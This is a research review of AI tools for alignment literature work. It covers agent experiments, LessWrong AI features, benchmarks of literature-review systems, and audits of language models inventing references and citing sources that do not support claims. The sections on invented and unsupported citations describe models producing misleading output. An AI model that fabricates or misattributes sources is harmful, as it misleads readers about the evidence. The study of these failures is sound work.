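Demski's verdict is out of date for experiments with a measurable result. Besides the agents that Chen and colleagues tested, there are nine Claude agents that Anthropic assigned to research weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model on a weaker model's judgments to simulate people supervising AI more capable than themselves. *Large Language Letters 04/16/2026* (zkiihne, 2026), a newsletter drafted by software, reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven. It also mentions limits on how far the methods generalized.

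Progress has been slower in theoretical work, at least by researchers' accounts. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026) asked about work on the mathematics of agents and goals, a field close to Demski's own. A researcher who works with David Lorell answered that the two of them tried a model about once a day. It worked best as a better search engine, finding known facts relevant to their problem. It could sometimes combine such facts into a dense proof, but it was almost always useless for anything novel. In a later reply, after Anthropic released Claude Fable, the researcher said the newest models were definitely better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and was still testing them on the rest.

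Other theorists have had more success. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, a LessWrong post of October 2026 that appears in LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*, studies conflicts between a person's present and future selves. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI, whereas Demski had made no progress on this kind of formal work two years earlier. Two accounts are too few to show how common such success is, but even the more sceptical one describes models as good at finding known results, which is most of what a question-answering assistant has to do.

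### Help built into the forums

In late 2024, LessWrong's developers introduced glossaries in which Claude picks out terms that readers may not know and writes short definitions, which appear when the reader hovers over a word. The developer behind the feature argued that hovering takes less than a second, while asking a chatbot takes five or ten seconds and interrupts the reading. By default, readers see only the definitions that the post's author has approved, but they can choose to see the others.

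Users soon found weak definitions. One definition described "Bayesian reinforcement learning" as an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning, which would not help a reader who didn't know the term. Another user objected that no person vouches for an AI's words. The developer accepted responsibility for the feature, but the critic replied that only an author who had checked a definition could vouch for it. At first, the software also sent a draft to Claude whenever an author with at least 100 karma saved it. The team turned this off after realising that some drafts were confidential.

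LessWrong now publishes instructions that let AI agents search the site, open posts in plain text, and sort comments by votes or date. In 2023, a commenter in the competition thread warned that the site's terms prohibited automated access. With live access, an assistant can read an author's latest edits and the objections in the comments, which a stored copy may lack. One option shortens posts by omitting some of the mathematics and tables, so it needs to be used with care.

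The same instructions cover help with drafts, a feature still in development. They tell an agent to open every source a draft cites, check whether the author has represented it accurately, and look for existing arguments the draft should mention. Text written by a model can go in a separate block labelled with the model's name.

General assistants can also work from whole documents. A commenter in the 2023 thread predicted that plain GPT-4, with a long enough context window, would beat any custom chatbot. Giving a model the whole post keeps a claim together with its caveats, but the user has to know which post to supply. An agent with access to LessWrong can search for relevant posts and read them in full. The main advantages left to a specialised chatbot are its selected sources and the human-written answers alongside it.

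### Has anyone measured the answers?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how accurately any of these assistants answer alignment questions. The McGill students thought AlignmentSearch gave much better answers than ChatGPT alone, and answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing, but this was their own impression. The review of Stampy's recordings is the closest thing to an independent check, but it had no scoring method or set of correct answers.

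The curated questions that a reader proposed for AlignmentSearch in 2023 would be a good start for a test. Some should concern claims that later work has corrected, because an assistant can answer these wrongly and still cite a real source that supports every sentence. User complaints can't replace such a test. The Stampy form collected only the errors that somebody noticed, and a newcomer would have little reason to report a fluent answer based on an outdated post.

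## How good are automated literature reviews?

The alignment chatbots remain largely untested, but researchers in other fields have tested systems that do a harder job, writing literature reviews. A literature review summarizes what people have found on a question, where they disagree and what remains open, and cites the work behind each point. Experts have often preferred the software's reviews to those written by other experts. But when researchers checked such reviews for the content a human author had considered essential, most of that content was missing.

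### How a review system works

A review system plans what to look for, searches, ranks the results and writes a draft. It then repeatedly looks for faults in the draft and searches again to fix them, whereas a chatbot like Stampy searches once and writes one answer.

Suppose the philosophy student asks for a review of whether AI systems can do alignment research. The first search might return only experiments in which AI agents did well. When the software prompts the model to criticise its draft, the model may flag the lack of objections and write a new query to find some.

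Some systems also follow references from paper to paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI research tools, lists this method as citation-graph traversal, alongside embedding search and deep research agents.

### Inside OpenScholar

OpenScholar is an unusually well-documented example because its makers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released the code, the models and the data. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, first described it in a preprint, and Nature published the study in February 2026. Its store holds 45 million open-access papers from before November 2024, cut into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words, each with the paper's title attached. It answers a question in five steps:

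1. **Search.** A retriever finds the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The language model also turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, Ai2's index of papers, and takes the ten most-cited papers for each. A web search of academic sites adds up to ten more results.
2. **Ranking.** A second model, the reranker, reads the question and a passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. This is more accurate than comparing two embeddings but much slower, so the reranker sees only the candidates from the first step. The software also favours highly cited papers and allows at most three passages from any one paper.
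3. **Drafting.** The language model writes an answer from the top passages (ten, in the tests on questions that need several papers) and cites them.
4. **Self-feedback.** The same model writes up to three comments on its draft, such as that it covers only one type of experiment. If something is missing, the model writes a new search query. It then revises the draft for each comment in turn.
5. **Citation check.** The model looks for claims that need a source and adds one from the passages where it can.

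Asai and colleagues removed OpenScholar's steps one at a time to measure what each contributes. With GPT-4o, OpenScholar scored 57.7 out of 100 for correctness on computer science questions. The score fell to 52.4 without the reranker and to 55.1 without self-feedback. Self-feedback made almost no difference to the correctness of 8B, a much smaller model with about eight billion parameters that the team had trained for the job.

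Revision can also make an answer worse. While preparing training data, the team had a model compare first drafts with final versions. It chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because repeated revision had over-edited the text or made it repetitive. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a model's self-criticism does not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim.

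Giving a model more passages to read does not reliably improve its answers. An ordinary 8B model wrote more correct answers with ten passages than with five, but did worse with more than ten. The version trained for OpenScholar still worked well with 20.

### What the experts preferred

To test the system, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. For 108 of the questions, 12 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote full answers with citations. All had at least three years of research experience and several publications. They could use Google and Semantic Scholar but not chatbots, and took 56 minutes per answer on average.

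Sixteen experts with the same qualifications then compared these answers with the software's. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody judged responses to their own questions. For each question, a judge saw one human answer and one from a model, scored both from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage and relevance, rated how useful they were, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

| System | Judges preferred the system | Tie | Judges preferred the human | Coverage score relative to the human answer |
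|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% | +0.9 |
| OpenScholar with the 8B model | 51% | 12% | 37% | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 32% | 14% | 54% | −0.2 |

GPT-4o alone had no search tool, and most of the references it gave were invented. The model is also long superseded. The test used the May 2024 version, and by September 2026 researchers working on a different review system were scoring results with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 32% is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, many of which can search the web. The more lasting result is that the same model went from 32% to 70% when OpenScholar supplied the papers and the feedback loop. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes a successor to OpenScholar, DR Tulu, that searches in several steps and writes longer reports.

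### Why a preferred answer can still be wrong

The judges' scoring form had no item for accuracy. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is long enough to see that one answer is broader or more clearly structured, but not to open a dozen cited papers. An expert will notice some errors without looking anything up, but would probably miss a fluent but mistaken account of a paper they had never read.

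Coverage seems to have influenced the judges most. Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of the judges' written explanations and found that 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organisation and 9% citations. Some judges complained that the models cited outdated papers or missed the most representative ones.

Longer answers have an advantage here. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that answers from the two OpenScholar versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, while human answers averaged 424. To test how much this mattered, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of OpenScholar's answers to about 333 words. Judges still preferred the shortened answers to the human ones, or called a tie, 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length alone therefore does not explain the result, but the experiment does not separate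 breadth from accuracy, since a short answer can still mention many papers and describe some of them wrongly.

Suppose one review describes ten papers and gets two wrong, while another describes five and gets them all right. The first still describes eight papers correctly, and a reader in a hurry may well choose it. But the second is much better for a reader who plans to build on an experiment that the first gets wrong.

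Asai and colleagues measured correctness separately, on 100 computer science questions. Annotators listed the key ingredients of a good answer, 4.4 per question on average, and GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer against the list. The ingredients counted for 60% of the score, and general qualities such as length, expertise and citations for the other 40%. OpenScholar's 8B version scored 51.1, ahead of GPT-4o alone at 45.0 and a rival system, PaperQA2, at 45.6. (The leads of 6.1% and 5.5% in Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release, match the differences in points on this scale.)

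Even the best version scored only 57.7, little more than half the marks, although judges preferred its answers to those written by experts 70% of the time on the other set of questions. The score is also biased toward answers that include background material, which language models are good at supplying. Asai and colleagues found that annotators often listed background that the question did not strictly require, so a concise, correct answer could lose marks for leaving it out.

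### PaperQA2 and questions with one right answer

PaperQA2, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also lets a model decide when to search again, gather evidence, follow citations or write. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 248 multiple-choice biology questions. Each answer was in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally in no other paper. Correctness is much easier to judge on these questions than in a review.

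PaperQA2 correctly answered 85.2% of the questions it attempted, compared with 73.8% for people who had biology doctorates or were working towards one. The people had about a week, could use any online tools and were paid more for correct answers. But PaperQA2 declined to answer 22% of the questions. If unanswered questions count as wrong, it got 66.0% right and the people got 67.7%, which is no real difference. PaperQA2 was better at leaving a question unanswered instead of answering it incorrectly, which is useful in a search tool.

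Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 check the claims in 93 biology papers against the rest of the literature. It found an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts confirmed 70% of them.

OpenScholar outperformed PaperQA2 in tests by Asai and colleagues, but their version of PaperQA2 may have performed worse than the original. They had to supply it with papers themselves and had no access to the paywalled papers that its developers could use.

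### How much do research agents miss?

Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScholar-Bench*, measured coverage more directly. They collected 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025 and gave each system only a paper's abstract. The system had to search arXiv, ignoring anything published after the paper, and write the paper's related-work section, which explains how earlier research bears on it. The human-written section then served as a reference for the facts and sources to include.

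OpenAI's DeepResearch had the highest overall score. An AI judge preferred its organisation to that of the human-written section 86% of the time, but DeepResearch's sections contained only 39% of the essential facts and cited only 19% of the important references.

Some of those misses may be harmless, because the human list is only one reasonable selection. The AI model that decided which references were important agreed with human annotators 66% of the time. When Patel and colleagues replaced arXiv's search with a commercial search service in their own system, it found 44% of the essential facts, up from 31%, but only 16% of the important references, up from 15%. It had evidently found many of the same facts in other papers.

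Better search would not solve the whole problem. When Patel and colleagues gave their system all the important references, it still included only 53% of the essential facts. Some of the missing facts may have come from the less important references, which it did not receive, but the model also seems to leave out much of what is in the references it was given.

Their main result, that no system scored above 31% overall, is harder to interpret. The overall score is a geometric mean of seven measures, so a very low score on one measure greatly lowers the overall score. One measure compares how often other papers have cited the system's sources with how often they have cited the human authors' sources. DeepResearch scored 12% on this measure, and every other system scored below 3%. Without it, DeepResearch's overall score would be about 36%, and the best version of Patel and colleagues' own system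 would score about 53%, overtaking it. The ranking therefore depends on whether a review should prefer highly cited papers, which is debatable.

OpenScholar found under 1% of the important references in this test, but it was running on a small open model, Llama 4 Scout, and could search only arXiv. Losing access to its own store of papers probably hurt its results a great deal.

All these models date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger, so the exact percentages are out of date. Well-written but incomplete reports have also appeared outside computer science. Constantin's *AI "Deep Research" Tools Reviewed* compared several commercial tools and found no problem with overt hallucination. The tools differed mainly in how many relevant answers they included and whether they drew on research papers or on public websites such as WebMD.

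### Newer systems

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads each paper in full, rather than relying on abstracts, and takes notes on its methods, assumptions and limitations. The system then groups the papers, records relations between them (for example, that one extends or replaces another) and examines the code released with some of them. Each section of the review can draw only on the papers assigned to it.

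In a blind comparison with human-written surveys, experts preferred DeepSurvey in 83% of 24 judgements and always rated it deeper. But an AI judge found adequate support for only 63% of its claims and considered only 57% of its citations relevant to the statements they accompanied. These results were still better than those of the four earlier systems in the comparison.

A deeper review can also be less reliable. When Yang and colleagues removed the stage that compares papers, the depth score fell from 7.9 to 7.3 out of 10, but citation accuracy rose very slightly. Accuracy probably rose because a comparison between two papers often goes beyond what either states, which makes it harder to support with a citation.

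Yang and colleagues also tested whether a review helps its reader with a practical task. They gave a coding agent one survey as its only literature and asked it to improve neural networks that solve equations from physics. The average error was 0.015 with DeepSurvey's survey, 0.065 with a human-written one and 0.129 with no literature. Nearly all of DeepSurvey's advantage comes from one of the four equations, which describes waves. On the other three, the average error was about 0.017 both with DeepSurvey's survey and with no literature. Each result is also the best of three runs. The experiment is therefore more useful as a design for future tests than as evidence that DeepSurvey works.

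In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined step-by-step records of these agents' work and identified three main kinds of failure in writing reports. An agent may overlook a conflict between sources and rely on the one it found first or the most prominent one. It may fill a gap in the evidence with what the model learned in training. It may also pick up side issues as the material accumulates and drift away from the question.

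### Would these results hold for alignment research?

We found no tests of these systems on alignment literature. The closest is an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which librarian agents wrote surveys for research agents to use. However, they graded the resulting training methods rather than the surveys, and an agent that tries many ideas can succeed despite a poor survey.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. The Shallow Review already sorts about 800 links by research agenda, so an evaluator could give a system the name of an agenda, block its access to the Review, and count how many of that agenda's links it finds. Researchers who work on the agenda could then mark the factual errors in the system's review.

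Scientists outside alignment have begun to use such systems to map whole fields. One example is *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, which warns that the gaps a model identifies in a literature may reflect its training data instead of the papers it retrieved. Demski noticed a similar bias in Claude's suggestions.

The existing results probably carry over best to experimental alignment papers, which resemble the papers in the tests. Patel and colleagues took some of their test papers from the arXiv categories where alignment researchers often post. DeepSurvey's score also dropped by only 0.16 points out of 10 on subjects outside computer science, while the earlier systems' scores dropped by 0.28 to 0.46. But researchers in those subjects, such as biology and psychology, also publish mainly in papers, so this comparison doesn't show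 how well the systems handle other formats.

OpenScholar is poorly suited to conceptual alignment research, partly because it searches only papers and academic sites. That restriction makes sense for biomedicine, but much conceptual alignment research appears on forums. Asai told the University of Washington that an early version using Google's search data sometimes cited a random blog post, which was one reason for grounding the system in papers.

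A ranking that favours citations can also hide recent corrections, as a minimum vote score on a forum can. OpenScholar uses citation counts to choose papers from Semantic Scholar and again to rank passages. A forum post may have no formal citations, and a new paper has had little time to collect any. For this reason, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on the safety of AI agents, selected its papers from 2025 and 2026 by relevance.

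It is also harder to say what a complete review of conceptual work would contain, and experts differ even in computer science. For ten questions on ScholarQABench, Asai and colleagues had two annotators write separate lists of key ingredients and scored the same answers against both. Excluding the general criteria, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In a review of whether people could use debate to supervise an AI system more capable than themselves, one researcher might require coverage of the experiments so far, while another might think them irrelevant because they used systems that were too weak. The same review could then score well on one researcher's list and badly on the other's.

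## How often do language models invent references?

Literature-review systems such as OpenScholar take their references from papers they have retrieved. A language model without a search tool produces references from what it learned in training, and it invents some of them. In recent tests, models without search invented from a tenth to nearly all of the references requested. In published papers, the share of references that are invented is much smaller, mostly below 1%, but it is growing and already amounts to well over 100,000 a year.

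### Why models invent references

Suppose the philosophy student asks a model without search for a paper on whether debate helps people supervise AI. If thousands of documents in the training data cite one such paper, its title, authors and year have appeared together so often that the correct reference is the most likely continuation. If only three documents cite it, no title is much more likely than the others, and the model may produce a reference with plausible but invented details.

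If this explanation is right, models should invent more references when fewer texts discuss a subject. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) supports this. It audited references that ten models gave in four fields. Every model invented more references when asked for recent works than for seminal ones, which many more texts discuss. The rate of invented references was lowest in language processing and AI, at 26.6%, and highest in structural engineering, at 50.1%, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in psychiatry. GPT-4o invented about 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less widely known disorders.

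Invented references also vary from one model to the next. Titles given by only one of Naser's ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more. Models have many of the same real works in their training data, but no common source for the references they invent.

The rates depend heavily on what counts as invented. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembled a database record, and counted everything below 80 as invented. With a cutoff of 65, the highest rate among the ten models falls from 56.8% to 23.8%. Most of the references that scored between 65 and 80 probably cite real works but get some details wrong.

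For alignment research, these results suggest that a model will usually cite famous machine learning papers correctly but do much worse with forum posts that few people have discussed. References to recent work are also at risk of being wrong, which matters in such a fast-growing field.

### Tests without a search tool

Walters and Wilder (2023) report an early test in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 invented 18%.

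The problem has persisted despite that improvement. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, with title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The 26 models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. The researchers counted a reference as real if the paper existed, even if it was not the one removed or did not support the passage.

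Software looked for each title in four indexes, including Google Scholar, and a person checked the near matches. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no paper. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0% named a real paper without one. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%. Invention rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The five models released in 2026 invented references 35.3% of the time on average.

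Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, stating that it could not supply reliable details. In 1,000 requests, it would decline 521 and answer 479, and 102 of the answers would be inventions. So the share of invented references among those it actually gave is

102 / 479 = 21.3%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined fewer than 3% of requests and invented references 13.0% of the time. A researcher is better off with a refusal than an invented paper, but a reference from Opus 4.8 was still more likely to be invented than one from Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing models needs to know both how often each one declines and how often it is wrong when it answers.

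The choice of passages may have made the test harder than everyday use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a published invention. They wanted to see whether the same text would lead models to invent the same reference again. It rarely did, and the models' inventions had little in common with the published ones. But some of these passages may have no obvious real source, which would raise the invention rate. The request for a complete reference may also have made models less likely to give a partial but honest answer.

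Other tests show a similar spread. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 40 research areas and found that they invented 14% to about 95% of their references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the version of ChatGPT-5 that ordinary users get on orthopaedic guidelines. It invented 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.1%, but fewer than half of its references were correct in every detail.

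### Real papers with the wrong authors

Many of those details are authors' names. Topaz and colleagues looked more closely at the 7,581 responses that named a real paper with a working identifier. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. Usually the model got the first author right and made up the others.

A likely reason is that texts often shorten a list of authors to the first name and "et al.", so a model sees the first author far more often than the rest. Models that are equally good at naming real papers can differ greatly in this respect:

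| Model | Responses naming a real paper with a working identifier | Share of those with the right authors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

No model was right in every detail in more than 54.6% of its responses, which was the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

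A misattributed citation of this kind does less harm than a fabricated reference, since a reader can still find the paper by searching for its title. But it can credit people who had nothing to do with the work and mislead newcomers who use names to learn who works on what. It is also harder to notice, because the title and link are both correct. Identifiers can be wrong too. One model gave the correct title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

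### How many invented references reach published work?

Authors can remove invented references before they publish. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many are published anyway. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mostly social science preprints) and PubMed Central (medical and biological journal articles).

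First, software searched two large databases for every title. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. Finally, the team looked up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Some references still matched nothing, but this happened before ChatGPT as well, for instance because no database covered the journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore used November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as a baseline and attributed only the later increase to language models:

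invented references in a month = all references that month × increase in the unmatched rate since November 2022

Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% are unmatched now. In a month with a million references, 7,000 are unmatched, and the method gives an estimate that 4,000 of these are invented, but it can't be used to identify which ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also compared references to the same journals over time, so that a shift towards citing obscure journals would not look like invention (*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*).

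| Archive | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references. This includes a projection for the last months of the year, which assumes that the number kept growing exponentially.

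The estimate could be too low because it leaves out real titles with invented coauthors, which were common in the test by Topaz and colleagues. It also treats a title as real if at least three Google Scholar records mention it, so an invented paper that enough authors copy will be counted as real. The estimate would be too high if ordinary mismatches became more common after 2022, for example because authors cited more preprints that databases had not yet added. To check for this, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive. The share they judged to be invented broadly matched the method's prediction.

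Counting individual cases gives a much lower figure. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an earlier audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in The Lancet, that found 4,046 invented references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The Lancet audit flagged invented titles whose identifiers led to unrelated papers, so it probably missed many invented references without identifiers. Both studies found a steep rise. In the Lancet audit, the share of papers with invented references grew from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

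Zhao and colleagues also examined what existing checks catch. arXiv gave them 30,981 submissions that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these submissions were invented. Moderation therefore removes some of the worst papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still appear on the site. Moderators mainly decide whether a paper is suitable for arXiv and may never read its references. Journals caught an even smaller share. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

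Most papers with invented references contain only a few, among many real ones. These papers come disproportionately from small teams and from authors with few earlier publications, who may be less likely to notice that a cited paper in their field does not exist.

### The conferences closest to alignment

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They used software to flag references whose titles it could not find, then checked the flagged papers by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 of the 2024 papers (0.28%) and 275 of the 2025 papers (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

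"Safety and Alignment in LLMs", a new subject area at EMNLP 2025, was among the areas with a higher share of affected papers. Sakai and colleagues suggest that new areas have trouble finding qualified reviewers. The main EMNLP programme and its companion volume had 105 affected papers across all areas, so the figure for alignment is probably based on only a few papers.

Two audits of papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, produced quite different results. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, checked the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 and reported at least 100 invented references in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues). *HALLMARK* (2026) puts the number of affected papers at 53, or about 1.1%. But *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that roughly one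 in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. Part of the difference must come from what each audit counted. Russinovich and colleagues included references that gave real papers largely wrong author lists, while GPTZero published only confirmed cases.

An invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors used a language model. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared four computing conferences before and after language models became common. They found no references to non-existent papers in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread over 13 papers. None of the authors had disclosed using AI to produce references. One of the 38 titles turned up on ResearchGate, where anyone can post papers, as an unfinished document with empty figures, uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

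Researchers disagree about how serious invented references are. The NeurIPS board argued that one does not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled blog post, accepts that the proofs and experiments may be fine but objects that the board's reply signals tolerance for made-up evidence. The board's argument is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether an experiment worked, but less helpful to a newcomer who uses the reference list to decide what to read next.

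### What changes when the model can search

A model that can search only needs to copy real references from its results. How much this helps depends on whether the model or ordinary software does the copying. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes a design in which the model writes only a short code for each source. Ordinary software checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and then inserts the full reference. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it cannot invent one. AlignmentSearch and the Stampy chatbot similarly build their links from stored records. Tay later tested 100 references from academic search tools and concluded that such tools almost never invent sources, although they do copy errors from their indexes.

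Models that write the references themselves still make a few errors, even when they have a list to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models had to cite papers from a set they were shown, and about 1.2% of the worst model's citations matched nothing in the set.

Commercial chatbots search the open web, which is harder to control. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to research questions. When a link did not open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy, because a copy would show that the page had once existed.

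Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not open, and between 3% and 13% had apparently never existed. The two deep research agents did worse than the eight simpler search systems, with 10.7% of links invented compared with 4.8%. But that gap comes entirely from one agent:

| System | Links per question | Invented | Real but offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
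| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Eight search systems | 3 to 24 | 3.0% to 8.8% | 0% to 5.2% |

A typical Gemini report would therefore contain about 15 links to pages that never existed, while an OpenAI report would contain one or two. OpenAI's agent did better than most of the simpler systems, so repeated searching does not by itself make a system invent more links. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems blend the addresses of several retrieved pages, and that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to citing pages it has visited. They could not confirm either idea without access to the companies' software.

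Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive does not cover the whole web. A real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as invented.

An invented link also doesn't mean that the work is invented. The system may have found a real paper but written its address incorrectly, in which case a search for the title will find it. A working link can also lead to a page unrelated to the reference. These percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the rates for invented titles in the tests without search.

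The systems in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier. The problem is partly fixable: when Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 a tool to test links before answering, the share of confirmed broken links fell below 1% for Claude and Gemini and to about 2.4% for GPT-5.1.

### Invented references in alignment writing

Sakai and colleagues document two cases relevant to AI safety. In the first, a 2025 paper cited "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly an ACL 2024 paper about jailbreaking language models. No such paper exists, but at least one other paper cites it, and Google Scholar has an entry for it. An author who looked up the title on Google Scholar would have found an entry apparently confirming that the paper was real.

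The second case involves a real report that OpenAI published on its own website in 2019. It is about safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trial and error without doing damage. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both list the report without its first author, Alex Ray, and with a broken link. According to Sakai and colleagues, an incorrect arXiv number for it has also spread to hundreds of later citations. People or ordinary software may well have caused these mistakes. The errors show how unreliable the records can be for work that a company posts on its own site, as AI companies often do with alignment research.

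Nobody appears to have audited the references in forum posts about alignment, so the evidence there is mostly personal reports, such as Demski's complaint about invented papers. At least one of the large audits also does not cover papers' references to such posts, because Zhao and colleagues told their language model to classify blogs as non-academic and exclude them.

One reason for leaving forum posts out is that automatic checkers rely on indexes that cover them poorly. A checker normally looks up a reference's DOI or searches for its title in databases of papers. It will probably find nothing for a genuine LessWrong post, just as it would for an invented one. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a real but poorly indexed reference can get the same score as a fabricated one. If a survey cites 100 real forum posts and two invented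 papers, the checker might flag all 102.

False alarms are common even where the indexes are good. In the audit by Sakai and colleagues, 2,256 papers had exactly one flagged reference, but only 123 of these papers contained an invented one. Most of the others were flagged because of scanning errors or small differences in the title. A checker for alignment writing would also have to handle pseudonymous authors, titles that change after publication, and posts that appear on more than one forum.

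One advantage of forum posts is that they usually cite by linking. A reader who clicks on an invented link will often see at once that the page does not exist, whereas an invented reference in a printed list looks like all the others. Mentions without a link are harder to check, as when a model attributes an argument to "a 2021 post by Paul Christiano".

A checker could search for such a post in a full copy of the forum. The May 2026 copy of LessWrong, for example, would include many posts that the databases lack. It would still miss deleted posts, personal blogs and anything newer, so after a failed search, a person should look further before concluding that the post was invented.

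## Do the cited sources support what is said?

A reference can name a real work, with the right authors and a working link, and still not support the sentence that cites it. A reader has to open the source and find the relevant passage to notice. In tests of systems that search the web, the share of citations with this fault has ranged from about 6% to more than 80%, so unsupported claims are a much bigger problem for these tools than invented references.

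### How a real source can fail a sentence

Sometimes a cited source is on the same topic as a claim but doesn't support it. The philosophy student might read in a tool's answer that debate helps people supervise AI, with a citation to a paper that proposes debate but includes no experiments. Embedding search makes this mistake easy because it finds text on a similar topic, whether or not that text supports the claim.

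A cited source may also support only a weaker claim than the one a model makes. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a research question. Forty of the questions came from papers newly accepted at COLM, a conference on language models, so the right answer was no. In reply, the models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question or differed from it in only one main respect, such as the method. Thirty-four of these claims were wrong. For example, GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. It called the question substantially studied and cited a paper that had used much more history per person and different privacy settings.

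When asked separately to compare each paper with the question, the models rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims. On a larger set of questions that Zyskind constructed, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

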